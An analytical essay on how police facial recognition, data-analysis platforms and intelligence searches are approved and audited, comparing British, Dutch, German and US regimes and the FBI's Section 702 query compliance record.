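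The false-alert rate therefore rises in proportion to the size of the list. If 50,000 people walk past, the expected numbers are as follows:

| Faces on the watchlist | Expected false alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008, or one in about 1,200 such deployments |
| 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 8 |
| 16,000 (typical of the Met in 2025) | 13 |

The number of true alerts depends on how many people on the list walk past. If ten do, the software should catch about nine. With the 10,000-face list, the police would then get about 17 alerts, nearly half of them wrong. In a search for one target, they have an 89% chance of an alert if the target walks past, and if they had good reason to expect that person, almost any alert will be right.

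The same calculation works for each name on a watchlist. Each added face produces 0.0008 false alerts, whoever it belongs to, and 0.89 true alerts multiplied by the chance that the person walks past. If that chance is below about one in 1,000, the name produces more false alerts than true ones. The chance is well above that for a man who lives near the high street, but it may not be for someone last seen in another city, and police who use almost the same list in every borough aren't checking. In November 2026 the Home Office promised a law under which police may use the technology only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That condition is weak unless it applies to each name, since at least one person on a list of 16,000 could be present almost anywhere.

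In the year to September 2025 the Met scanned more than three million faces, by its own count, and reported ten false alerts. At the rates above, there would have been around 800. The most likely reason for the difference is a stricter threshold, because false alerts disappeared at 0.64 in Mansfield's test. The figure of ten also depends on officers recording their mistakes. If that figure is roughly right, false alerts are not the main objection to a long watchlist at the stricter threshold, though Liberty notes that eight of the ten people were Black. The remaining objection is that the police have no particular reason to look for most of the people on the list in the place being scanned.

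A small change in the threshold can matter as much as a large change in the watchlist. At thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, false alerts increased and affected significantly more Black people, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. An approval should fix the threshold so that nobody lowers it when there are few alerts. A threshold can only be interpreted for a particular product. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* tested another system at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, on a different scale. Reviewers should ask for a tested false-alert rate at the planned threshold and watchlist size, and compare it with the rate in live use.

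### Approving 300,000 searches a year

A reviewer could spend an hour or two on each live deployment. Retrospective searches are too numerous for that, because police run at least 300,000 a year on the national database and some forces also search their own local systems.

Britain already has an independent service that handles this volume of requests. British police used to approve their own requests for communications data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court or independent body should approve such requests, and in 2019 the UK government opened the Office for Communications Data Authorisations (OCDA) to do this. OCDA has since become part of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, according to IPCO's *Annual Report 2024*.

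OCDA's staff sort requests by urgency. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*, they aim to decide the most pressing requests within six working hours, others within one working day, and the rest within four. The police and other authorities approve genuinely urgent requests themselves. The OCDA official handling any other request can authorise it, reject it or return it for rework. Officials reject a request only if they consider it so flawed that it would be unlawful, so there are very few rejections. They return most of the requests they don't approve, often to get more detail.

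The 2024 total of 345,567 authorisations includes urgent requests approved outside OCDA, so OCDA's own caseload was smaller. But 300,000 face searches would still be a workload of the same order as the one Britain has sent for outside approval since 2019.

If each search takes a reviewer 15 to 30 minutes, and each reviewer spends 1,500 hours a year on cases, the service would need roughly 50 to 100 full-time reviewers to handle 300,000 searches a year. At £60,000 each, including overheads, they would cost £3 million to £6 million a year, excluding computers and night shifts. For comparison, the government is spending £11 million on more live facial recognition vans. The number of searches nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, so it may not stay at 300,000, and another doubling would double the staff needed.

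Liberty accepts that independent approval is "not feasible" for retrospective searches. On these figures, that seems too pessimistic. A bulk service is affordable, but it is harder to say whether it would be worth the money. In 15 minutes a reviewer can check that the offence is serious enough, that the police obtained the image lawfully and that the form is complete, but not whether the detective's account is true. Unlike a local superintendent, a central office would see every force's requests, so it could notice a force that keeps submitting blurred images, or one that has searched for the same person twenty times.

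### Which uses need an outsider

Most proposals would require outside approval for some uses and leave the rest to the police, but they disagree about which uses need it. Gikay would decide by the seriousness of the offence. He thinks approval by superintendents works well and sees no evidence that it doesn't, so he would let police use the technology for serious crimes on their own authority. He would require independent approval for minor offences that the law would otherwise exclude. Liberty would decide by the type of technology, requiring independent approval for every live deployment.

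| Use | Gikay | Liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Live, for serious crime | Superintendent | Independent body, for the AI Act's purposes only |
| Live, for minor offences alone | Independent body, exceptionally | Banned |
| Custody images, serious crime | Police | Police, if the offence would also justify keeping DNA |
| Custody images, minor offences | Police | Not allowed |
| Passport or immigration photographs, serious crime | Senior officer | Opposed; in extreme cases, independent body |
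| Passport or immigration photographs, minor offences | Independent body, exceptionally | Not allowed |
| Live search for a specific missing person | No test of seriousness | Independent body |

Gikay's scheme sends the least serious crimes to the independent reviewer, which is the reverse of what most surveillance law does. He argues that the public benefit is plain when police are looking for a murderer, but that for a minor public order offence somebody should ask whether scanning a crowd is worth it. The government's survey of 3,920 adults gives his ordering some support, as 89% accepted live facial recognition for murder and 56% for antisocial behaviour.

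Gikay's test leaves the police to decide whether their own case is serious. It also ignores other problems, since even a murder inquiry can use a badly chosen watchlist or put cameras outside a mosque. Several outside bodies, including the Information Commissioner and the police inspectorate, share the oversight of police face recognition. But the Home Office concedes that police use of facial images, unlike DNA and fingerprints, has no specific statutory oversight. Problems could easily go unnoticed, which may explain the lack of evidence against superintendents. Liberty's findings about uniform watchlists and the unexplained inclusion of children add to this concern. Gikay can fairly reply that clear statutory limits on offences would leave a superintendent with much less discretion than today.

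The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, takes a position closer to Liberty's. It has proposed a risk-based rulebook similar to the AI Act and doubts that some current deployments are lawful, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*.

The volumes make a compromise possible. Liberty's journalists counted just over a thousand searches of the passport database in two years, and 110 of the immigration database in 2024. That is around 600 a year, which two or three people could review with care. Live deployments would also be manageable. Even if fifty vans each went out on 200 days a year, the police would make 10,000 applications, about 3% of the number of retrospective searches. Spending two hours on each application would take 13 or 14 reviewers.

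An independent body could approve all live use, every search of photographs that people gave the state for some other purpose, and searches that follow a known person through hours of recorded video, which reveal the most about someone's life. The police would keep control of ordinary searches of custody images, which they could run only for offences above a minimum level of seriousness, and inspectors would examine a sample of the logs. This would leave most searches without prior approval, including the kind most likely to misidentify someone. The reason for the compromise is cost, and a government that thought misidentification the greater danger could reasonably pay for the bulk service instead.

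It is not yet clear what the British government will choose. The Home Office announcement of November 2026 mentions a watchdog that can scrutinise forces and seek injunctions, but no role for it in approving deployments. Two weeks later William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what the tests of necessity and proportionality would look like. He also reported that practice differed between forces at the live deployments he had observed. A common application form would help make practice more consistent, whoever approves the deployments.

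### Delay, paperwork and ways round the rules

Police can object that outside approval delays urgent work. A detective with a clear picture of a robber wants a name before the robber leaves town, which may be sooner than four working days. The objection is weak for live deployments, since forces plan most of them in advance. An exception like OCDA's would answer it for urgent searches of either kind. Gikay, who wants outside approval only rarely, accepts that fast-track approval, or approval after the event, can prevent harmful delay. The Dutch experience suggests that the exception needs a penalty, such as deleting the results, when the police had no good reason to claim urgency.

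The paperwork is a better objection. If a detective takes 20 minutes to fill in each application, 300,000 applications would take 100,000 hours, a year's work for more than 65 officers. That is about as much labour as the reviewing itself, and it would take time away from investigations. Software could fill in much of the form from the case file, but the detective would still have to write the reasons, which are what make approval worthwhile.

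Too much procedure may also push officers towards tools that nobody records. In his *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, warns that strict rules could stifle police use of ordinary technology, or encourage officers to use computers away from the office. He thinks the present code on covert surveillance already makes police too ready to seek authorisation just to analyse readily available online information. The risk exists even with few rules. Liberty's journalists found that Met computers had accessed PimEyes, a private face search site, 2,337 times in three months, at a time when official searches needed no outside approval. Liberty would ban such tools. A ban would work better if the official route were quick, which is another reason to keep the form for custody searches short.

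### The case for a ban

Some critics think better approval procedures would not solve the problem. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argues that facial recognition is a disproportionate interference with people's rights "in and of itself", and that broad prohibitions should apply to all live use. On this view, a judge's approval only decides who may scan the crowd, and the cameras still process everyone who walks past, however short the watchlist.

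Some of the harm is also unrelated to matches. Hall, who is not an abolitionist, observes that the possibility of being watched makes ordinary life less comfortable, whether or not the camera works. Liberty cites a 2019 survey by the London Policing Ethics Panel in which 38% of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where the police used live facial recognition. People don't always do what they say in surveys, so the true share may be smaller, but those who do stay away will not appear in any police record.

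An approving body can still reduce the number of bystanders scanned, if the law lets it look beyond the single application. That number depends on the place and the hours. A reviewer can halve the hours, refuse a busy station when the suspect uses a quiet one, or set each force a yearly limit on faces scanned. Such a limit could take account of how many arrests the scans lead to. The Met recorded 962 arrests in the year when it scanned more than three million faces, or one arrest for over 3,000 people. If a reviewer had that ratio for each site, it could stop the deployments that scan the most people per arrest. The Dutch board makes a similar check when it compares what the intelligence services collected with what they had promised.

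Gikay adds that a ban would have prevented the police from learning how to use the technology safely and deprived lawmakers of evidence. He is right that without deployments there would be no arrest figures, but the figures do not settle much. The Home Office credits a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in six months, and cites a 10.5% fall in overall crime in the area. It gives no comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, so the fall may have had other causes. The arrest totals also do not show how many of those people the police would have found anyway.

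None of this will satisfy someone who believes that the state should never check the identity of people it does not suspect. That objection is about values, and most of the public seems not to share it. In the government's survey, 8% said that live facial recognition for crime was never acceptable, though only 24% said it always was. Campaigners also seem to be preparing in case they lose the argument for a ban. If there is no ban, Statewatch wants an independent body with power to refuse any request. In June 2026 digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter listing the "minimum, necessary" protections for the new law, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026).

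The case for a ban is strongest at protests. The Home Office has suggested that police might justify using face recognition ahead of a demonstration if it helps to keep the event safe. Liberty would never allow it, because marchers reveal their politics by turning up and may have good reasons to want anonymity. A reviewer is badly placed to judge how many people the scanning would deter, since nobody can count those who stay at home. A ban on live scanning at protests could still let police, with outside approval, search for the face of a person filmed committing a violent assault in the crowd, which is the Home Office's other example. Liberty would forbid that too, and its objection is reasonable if police begin to treat every minor scuffle as an assault. A high threshold of seriousness would prevent most of that misuse.

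## Approving a system when there is no single search to approve

A face search starts from a face or a watchlist, so a reviewer can ask why the police want to find those people. Many other police and security tools do not start from a particular person. Some look for connections among everyone in a set of linked databases, while others score people or places for risk. A language model can process every message on a seized phone or in a large store of intercepted messages.

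A warrant fits these tools poorly because it depends on having reasons for suspicion before the search. Here, any suspicion comes out of the analysis. The police could tell a judge only that the data might contain something useful.

The likely errors also depend mostly on the system. Suppose software scores a million people, of whom 100 are planning a serious crime. It flags 90 of the 100, and 1% of everyone else. The police then have about 10,000 names, and fewer than one in 100 belongs to someone planning a serious crime. An officer can have excellent reasons for running the software and still get that result.

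Language models raise a slightly different problem. A warrant may let detectives search a phone for evidence of drug dealing, and in the past they had no time to read much else on it. A model can read everything on the phone and answer questions about the owner's health or politics as quickly as questions about drug dealing.

The alternative is system-level authorisation, in which an outside body approves a tool or dataset for a class of uses. The body specifies the permitted data, purposes, methods and users, and sets an end date. Officers then record a reason for each use, and auditors check a sample. Because the outside body does not see each decision, oversight depends heavily on how tightly it sets the limits.

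### Bulk datasets in Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created a system of this kind for Britain's three main intelligence agencies. It covers "bulk personal datasets", which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies and are unlikely to become so. The electoral roll is an example.

An agency that obtains a dataset has three months to decide whether to keep it, or six if it was created abroad. It may not use the data in investigations during that time. To keep the data, it normally needs a warrant approved by both a minister and a Judicial Commissioner, known as the double lock. A class warrant covers a type of dataset, such as travel records, so the agency can add another of the same type without a new application. A specific warrant covers one dataset, and the agency must apply for one if the data include health records or raise "novel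 or contentious issues". Each warrant lists the purposes for which analysts may search the data. Warrants last 12 months, and renewal needs both approvals again.

IPCO reports that in 2024 the Commissioners refused one of 90 class warrants and approved all 69 specific warrants. With so few applications, they had time to read each one closely. The stated purposes are a weaker safeguard. IPCO found that the agencies rely on the full range of permitted purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and that nobody has ever applied to modify a purpose. It thinks some descriptions may be too general, though the agencies may need room to respond to a crisis. A police platform approved for "preventing crime" would have the same weakness.

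The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added a category with lighter rules for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy. The part of the law that sets out this test, *Bulk personal dataset authorisations* (2024), lists factors that include whether people made the data public themselves. The UK government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), gives the example of a collection of news articles published under editorial control.

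For these datasets, the head of the agency gives the authorisation instead of the minister. A Judicial Commissioner normally has to approve each dataset first, but in urgent cases the agency can start and get approval afterwards. The Commissioner can also approve a whole category, and the agency can then add datasets that it considers to fall within that category without asking again. The Commissioner reviews whether the data meet the low-privacy test.

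David Anderson, a lawyer and member of the House of Lords, endorsed the idea in a 2023 review for the UK government, on condition that a Judicial Commissioner approve each dataset or class. The campaign group Privacy International objects in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* that the category contradicts long-standing principles of privacy law and lacks safeguards that human rights law requires. The category seems harmless for a newspaper archive but much less so for photographs that people have posted online, because face recognition can use them to identify almost anyone.

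The Commissioners have noticed this problem, and raised concerns about the definitions when the agencies showed them draft categories. In its draft code, the government suggested that an agency's plan to build machine-learning models with data could be relevant to whether the data belong in the lighter category. IPCO agreed that the use matters, but replied that for some models it might count against putting the data there.

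Another new set of rules covers data that an agency searches on someone else's system without copying it. These searches need the double lock, but IPCO warns that auditing them may often be technically impossible, or unwise because a log would reveal whom the agency was looking for.

### What the German court required

The British rules apply only to the intelligence agencies, and each warrant covers a dataset or a type of dataset. The rules give less guidance on combining many datasets that are each acceptable on their own. Germany's constitutional court addressed such combinations in a case about the police.

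Hesse's police used a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to search across databases that had previously been separate. Palantir, an American company, supplied the software and has also sold to police in Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Kolain (2025) in *Regulatory sandboxes in law enforcement*. Hesse's law let officers analyse stored data to prevent serious crimes, subject to a case-by-case assessment. Hamburg had almost the same law but had not yet used it. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that both laws violated people's right to control information about themselves (*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis*, 2023).

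The Federal Constitutional Court (2023) treated the analysis as an intrusion separate from the original collection, because linking old records can produce new knowledge, up to something close to a full profile. The seriousness of the intrusion depends partly on the data used. Neither of the laws the court reviewed separated suspects from victims and witnesses, and the police could include records of every phone that had connected to a particular mast. Connecting the system to the internet would make the intrusion even more serious, while leaving out biometric data or requiring officers to add files by hand would make it less serious.

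The methods matter as much. Checking for a known name is a minor intrusion, but an open search by software for statistical oddities that nobody had a reason to suspect is serious, as is a machine's assessment of how dangerous someone is. The court was also concerned about errors, discrimination and software that is hard to scrutinise, which a private or foreign supplier could tamper with unnoticed.

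The worse the intrusion, the stronger the grounds that police need:

| What the law lets police do | Grounds they need |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles, run open searches or use complex matching | An "identifiable danger" to something as weighty as life, liberty or the security of the state |
| Use limited data and methods, with a less serious intrusion | Either an identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or the protection of especially weighty ones |
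| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only dangerous places | A use that respects the purpose for which the police collected the data |

A danger is identifiable when specific facts indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and which people may be involved. General experience of crime is not enough.

If lawmakers want the police to act earlier than that, the statute itself must limit the data and the methods and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. The authorities can fill in technical details but must publish them. It is not enough for the police to configure their software cautiously. The states also pointed out that unlimited analysis was not yet technically possible, but the court based its assessment on what the law allows.

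The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It let Hesse's stay in force until September 2023 at the latest, but only where police suspected a particularly serious crime and similar crimes were likely to follow and threaten life or the state. Officers had to explain each use in writing and leave out data from phone-tapping, undercover work and similar methods.

Police can object that an identifiable danger is often what they hope to discover. Hesse's government argued that officers could not search such large and varied records by hand in time, and the court accepted that automated analysis served a legitimate aim and was necessary. The court offered lawmakers a choice between a powerful tool with a strict threshold and a limited tool that police can use earlier. With either tool, police could miss a plot that has no known warning signs.

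Kolain proposes developing the software and the law together in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised test before general use, so that police do not buy a system that a court later forbids. This seems sensible for a new kind of tool, although a regulator who helped design a system may find it harder to reject.

The court did not decide who should check that the threshold is met, because it did not admit the complaints on that point. It observed that effective oversight needs written reasons for each use, and that complex software may need monitoring over time. Random checks could be enough for the rest. The court did not call for an independent body to approve a platform beforehand, which the British regime does well. A good system for the police could combine Britain's procedure with Germany's limits on data and methods.

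### What overseers have done about AI

Since 2024, intelligence overseers have mostly gathered information and drawn up questions. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), from New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, surveys the rules that might apply. In Britain, IPCO (2025) described the uses of AI it is interested in and said that inspectors would ask the authorities how they use AI. These uses include helping to write warrant applications and analysing data collected under warrants, even when the AI is a feature of ordinary office software.

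IPCO mainly wants to know whether AI increases how many people an authority can investigate. This is a good concern, because staff shortages have always limited surveillance in ways not written into any warrant. IPCO's head, Brian Leveson, also discussed the challenges of new technology at a 2025 security conference, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*.

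IPCO's panel of technical advisers went further in IPCO's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). It lists questions for four stages: the idea for a model, its training and testing, its operation, and the use of its results. Some would improve any application for approval:

- Why is the past a good guide to future behaviour here, and why would simple rules not do the job?
- Who may change the settings, and when?
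- Could more intrusion during training mean less during use?
- Does the system produce results faster than people can check them?
- Do its results feed straight into another model, or into its own retraining?

The aid has no right or wrong answers and is neither IPCO's policy nor the legal test of proportionality, so a Commissioner who wanted to refuse a system would still have to rely on the ordinary law. IPCO's remit covers investigatory powers such as interception and hacking, so a police platform that links only ordinary crime records would probably fall outside it.

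The United States had more detailed rules for a while. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, with a framework for how defence and intelligence agencies could use AI. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It classed others as "high-impact", including real-time identification from biometrics alone for military or police action. For these, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it. But the agencies applied the rules themselves, and their own chief AI officers could grant waivers.

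On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance, according to ExecutiveGov. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises it as a plan to adopt AI faster while ensuring that systems are robust and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, finds the administration more cautious than when it took office in 2025. Both can be right, because Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's own earlier policy rather than Biden's. The 2024 rules lasted less than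 20 months, which is a reason to put such limits in a statute.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, explains in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box* why this kind of oversight is so hard. Security agencies are one black box because the public cannot see what they do, and many AI systems are a second because even their users cannot trace how they reach a result.

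Agency secrecy and opaque AI systems each make the other a bigger problem. The public cannot see into a secret agency, so it relies on agency lawyers, inspectors and committees with security clearance, who ask officials for their reasons. But officials who relied on an opaque system may not know the reasons. Secrecy also keeps out the independent researchers, journalists and defence lawyers who find many of the faults in public systems. Deeks worries that it will become harder to tell whether agencies act lawfully and competently. She has suggested that Congress regulate the riskiest uses of AI somewhat as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's approval and notice to Congress.

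A sceptic can reply that human judgement is opaque too. An overseer can run software a thousand times on known cases and measure its errors, which nobody can do with an experienced analyst. The reply is strong, but it assumes that the overseer has the system, suitable test data and people who know how to use them. Secrecy therefore seems a harder obstacle to oversight than the opacity of AI. The NSA's alert list suggests that ordinary software can be opaque too, since no single person at the agency fully understood it. Police work is less secret, but a supplier's commercial confidentiality can have much the same effect.

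### Testing for abilities that nobody declared

Even an honest description of a system can be incomplete. Software that searches video for a particular object, such as every appearance of one car, could save police a great deal of viewing time. In *Emergent AI Surveillance*, Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo (2025) studied whether such software could also follow people, even if nobody had trained it to.

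Researchers trained two versions of each model on video clips, one with about 1,800 people among the objects and one with every person removed. They then tested how well both versions could find other pictures of a given person. The score, called mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the correct pictures come at the top of the results. One model, CLIP, scored 88.7 after training with people and 86.8 without.

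CLIP had already learned from a huge collection of internet images, which include people, so the researchers also trained a version from scratch without any images of people. It still scored 78.4. On two standard sets of low-resolution images, which are closer to real surveillance footage, the pretrained model scored only 33.8 and 23.5. It is far from reliable on these images, but its scores are again close to those of the version trained with people.

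The models did not need faces, and still scored 25.6 on one of the low-resolution sets when the pictures were cropped to show only upper clothing. Such a system works best over a short period, before people change their clothes. The researchers think EU law probably does not treat this as biometric identification, because clothing is not a stable or unique feature. If they are right, police could follow someone from camera to camera with a tool that falls outside the rules for face recognition.

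The researchers tried two safeguards. One removes anything that looks like a person from the searchable index, and the other trains the model to treat pictures of the same person as different. Together they cut the score for finding people in the original clips from 86.8 to 1.7, while the score for finding objects fell from 89.9 to 82.0. When the researchers tested the second safeguard alone with cropped pictures of people, the model recovered some of its ability to find them.

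An approving body should therefore test a system's other capabilities as well as its intended use. It could give an object-search tool photographs of people, or ask a language model approved for finding drug deals to identify the phone owner's religion. If the system succeeds, the police can add a technical block, or the body can approve the system under the stricter rules that apply to that capability. No test can cover every use, so the approval should also forbid undeclared uses and require a record of each query.

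### When to ask again

Approval has to expire, but a year is a long time for software. If every security update needed a new application, police would put off updating, so minor changes should need only a notice to the approving body and a repeat of the original tests. Fresh approval should follow when:

- the police add a new kind of data, or connect the system to the internet or another agency's records;
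- they want to use it for a new purpose, for less serious offences or with a new group of users;
- the method changes, for example from matching names to open searches or risk scores;
- a retrained model or a new setting makes the test results clearly worse, overall or for one group of people;
- the results start to feed another system without a person checking them;
- anyone discovers that the system can do something important that the application left out.

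## After-the-fact audit in intelligence agencies

Most of the events on that list come to light only if someone examines the system after it is approved. Intelligence agencies have had outside auditors for decades, and how much they found has depended on practical matters, such as whether they could use the agency's computers or had to ask for a printout.

### What three auditors can see and order

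In Britain, IPCO employs inspectors as well as the judges who approve warrants. In the United States, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check how the FBI searches data collected under Section 702, which targets foreigners abroad. The Netherlands has a review committee, CTIVD, separate from the board that approves requests in advance.

| | IPCO inspectors | US Justice Department lawyers | CTIVD |
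|---|---|---|---|
| Records they see | Applications, warrants and analysts' written reasons, with a legal right to examine systems | Weekly logs of searches that the FBI sends them | The services' own systems, directly |
| How they choose what to check | Samples picked for scheduled visits | Every search labelled as concerning an American, and samples of the rest | Subjects they choose, and operations the services must report |
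| What they can order | Nothing directly, but IPCO's judges can refuse the next warrant | Nothing directly, but they must report breaches to the surveillance court | An end to some operations and destruction of the data, since July 2024 |

Inspectors from Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) visit the intelligence agencies several times a year. They read a sample of applications, compare them with what officers did, and question staff. Between visits, IPCO relies on error reports. An authority that finds it has broken the rules, for example by tapping the wrong number, must report this within ten working days of establishing the error. This procedure reveals only what an agency recognises as a mistake, which proved a serious weakness at MI5.

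The American lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's search systems, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). If a log entry is unclear, they ask the FBI's internal auditors or email the person who ran the search. They also visit the largest field offices every other year, and the others every three or four years, to interview staff and check a sample of searches. The lawyers' division both audits the FBI and represents the government, including the FBI, before the surveillance court.

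### Supervision while an operation runs

CTIVD's researchers can look up an operation without asking the services for the file. Under the ordinary intelligence law, however, its review department can only publish findings and recommendations. In 2020 it found that the services had kept bulk datasets for longer than the law allowed, but the ministers declined to destroy the data. In 2022, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained, the committee's complaints department, whose decisions are binding, ordered the services to destroy five such datasets.

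The temporary law of July 2024 on foreign cyber programmes gave CTIVD binding powers over some operations while they are under way. State hackers can move to a new server within hours, and the services used to need fresh permission, with the board's approval, to follow them. The services can now add a target's new server or device to an existing permission and notify the committee. CTIVD can stop the operation and order the services to destroy what they collected, and the minister can appeal to the Council of State.

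The board still approves the original request, so the law moves only the later decisions to CTIVD. That seems reasonable for an operation that lasts months and changes daily. But a supervisor can follow only some operations closely, and by the time it steps in, the intrusion has already happened. The model would fit police face recognition less well, because a live deployment lasts a few hours and the supervisor would need to watch the system as it ran. In the EU, the *Prokuratuur* judgment also makes it doubtful that later supervision could replace prior approval.

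### How FBI searches went wrong

The Section 702 database also contains messages from Americans who write to foreign targets. FBI staff can search it for a name, a phone number or an email address. A search must aim to retrieve foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored, and rest on specific facts that make a result likely.

For several years after 2008, audits found few problems. From about 2016, Justice Department lawyers saw improper searches increase. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practice broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The FBI's practice improved little over the next two years. The department's Office of the Inspector General lists improper searches in 2020 and 2021 for people arrested in connection with the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than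 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

In May 2023 the *Washington Post* reported, from a newly declassified court opinion, that the FBI had misused the database more than 278,000 times. The FBI counts each search term separately, so a single decision to search for a list of donors adds thousands to the total. The number of bad decisions was therefore much smaller, but every person on such a list was still improperly searched for.

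The improper searches had several causes that reinforced each other. The FBI's systems searched many databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user opted out. The designers chose this default to reduce the risk of missing a threat, but it meant many staff searched the data without knowing it. A "batch" tool also let them run a long list of terms on one justification. Some staff misunderstood the rule and thought they could search for damaging information about anyone they were vetting. Training had not corrected this, and the FBI and the lawyers who audited it disagreed on what "reasonably likely" meant. In 2021 the court called the FBI's interpretation "unreasonably lenient".

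Unlike the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI did not require staff to write down why a search for an American was likely to find foreign intelligence. An auditor who found a suspicious search therefore often had no way to judge the reason for it.

### What the FBI changed

The FBI's first remedy, in 2019, was to require staff to give a reason, which they could choose from a menu of common ones, before reading the results of a search for an American. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing from a menu produced a real statement of facts, and the FBI then required staff to write their own reasons. Some staff found ways to read the results without writing anything, so since September 2023 they have had to write the reason before the search runs.

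In summer 2021 the FBI changed the default so that searches exclude Section 702 data unless the user asks to include it. From June that year, batches of 100 or more searches needed a lawyer's approval, and since 2023 all batches have needed it. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 wrote these changes into law. It also requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for information about an American, requires the Justice Department to audit all such searches within 180 days, and bars the FBI, with narrow exceptions, from searching the data solely for evidence of a crime.

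Improper searches fell sharply. Of the searches that the Justice Department's lawyers reviewed, the share that did not meet the legal test fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year after the act. In that year they reviewed 9,089 searches labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 that broke the rules in some way, so 98.6% complied. The 127 included

- 37 with typing errors in the search term;
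- 13 that were broader than they should have been, mostly because the user forgot to apply a limit the lawyer had approved;
- 18 without enough facts to justify the search;
- 49 without a lawyer's approval, nearly half of them in the first two months of the new rule;
- 10 with other faults in the approval or the written reason.

A government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives a slightly higher rate of 98.9%.

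The trend is probably real, but the earlier percentages are unreliable. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) explains that they came from small samples of field offices. In the six months to May 2024, one analyst's misunderstanding raised the FBI's overall error rate from 1.61% to 5.29%. President Trump dismissed PCLOB's three Democratic members in January 2025.

The FBI's total searches for Americans also fell, from 3.2 million in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half, after the default changed. Almost all of the 3.2 million came from a few batches run by one user looking for possible victims of a Russian cyberattack, so the new default explains much less of the drop than the timing suggests.

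The decline continued through 2024. PCLOB's annual figures for separate search terms were 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

Fewer searches mean less intrusion, as the court has noted. But several officials told the inspector general that agents may now avoid searches they ought to run. Some staff call the penalties "FISA jail", and others complain of the paperwork or of "audit fatigue". Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied why searches fell, so it is hard to say how many useful searches agents have avoided. The department has heard that some agents read through the data by hand instead of searching it, which is slower and would also leave auditors less to check.

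### Searches the audit did not count

The full audit covers every search that the FBI labels as a search for an American. If a user labels an American as a foreigner, the search skips both the lawyer's approval and the full audit. The Justice Department samples the other searches to look for these errors. In the year after the act, it found 66, or 0.6% of the sample, and one person with outdated guidance had made 37 of them. The FBI also found that an employee had once deliberately used the wrong label to see results without writing a reason.

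Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI had an "Advanced Filter Function" that let users pick a case file, phone number or account from a menu and read the messages of people in contact with foreign targets. The Justice Department concluded that selecting people this way amounted to searching the raw data, and the FBI switched the tool off.

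According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing by a legal research and advocacy group, the department learned of the tool only in August 2024, and until early 2025 nobody counted these searches, recorded the reasons for them, approved them or audited them. The briefing points out that the low total for 2024 is therefore incomplete and that the 98.6% compliance rate covers only the searches that reached the auditors.

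Whether the tool did much harm is disputed. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes it as a menu that let agents narrow their searches. When the inspector general reported in October 2025, the lawyers had only recently raised with the court the concern that using it might count as a search. But even if the milder account is right, agents used a function that the law might well treat as a search, and the auditors could not check how they used it because the logs they received did not record its use. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which describes the problem, is dated 18 March 2025, but the government did not release it to the public until six months later.

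The secret opinion of March 2026 apparently concerns similar conduct. According to press reports cited by the Brennan Center, the FBI went on using a similar filter, seemingly with the Justice Department's agreement, and the NSA and CIA have comparable tools. If so, better logs alone would not have helped, because the auditors had accepted the agency's view of what counts as a search. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator who has seen the opinion, told colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans. He added that the administration had refused the Senate intelligence committee leaders' request to publish it by 15 May.

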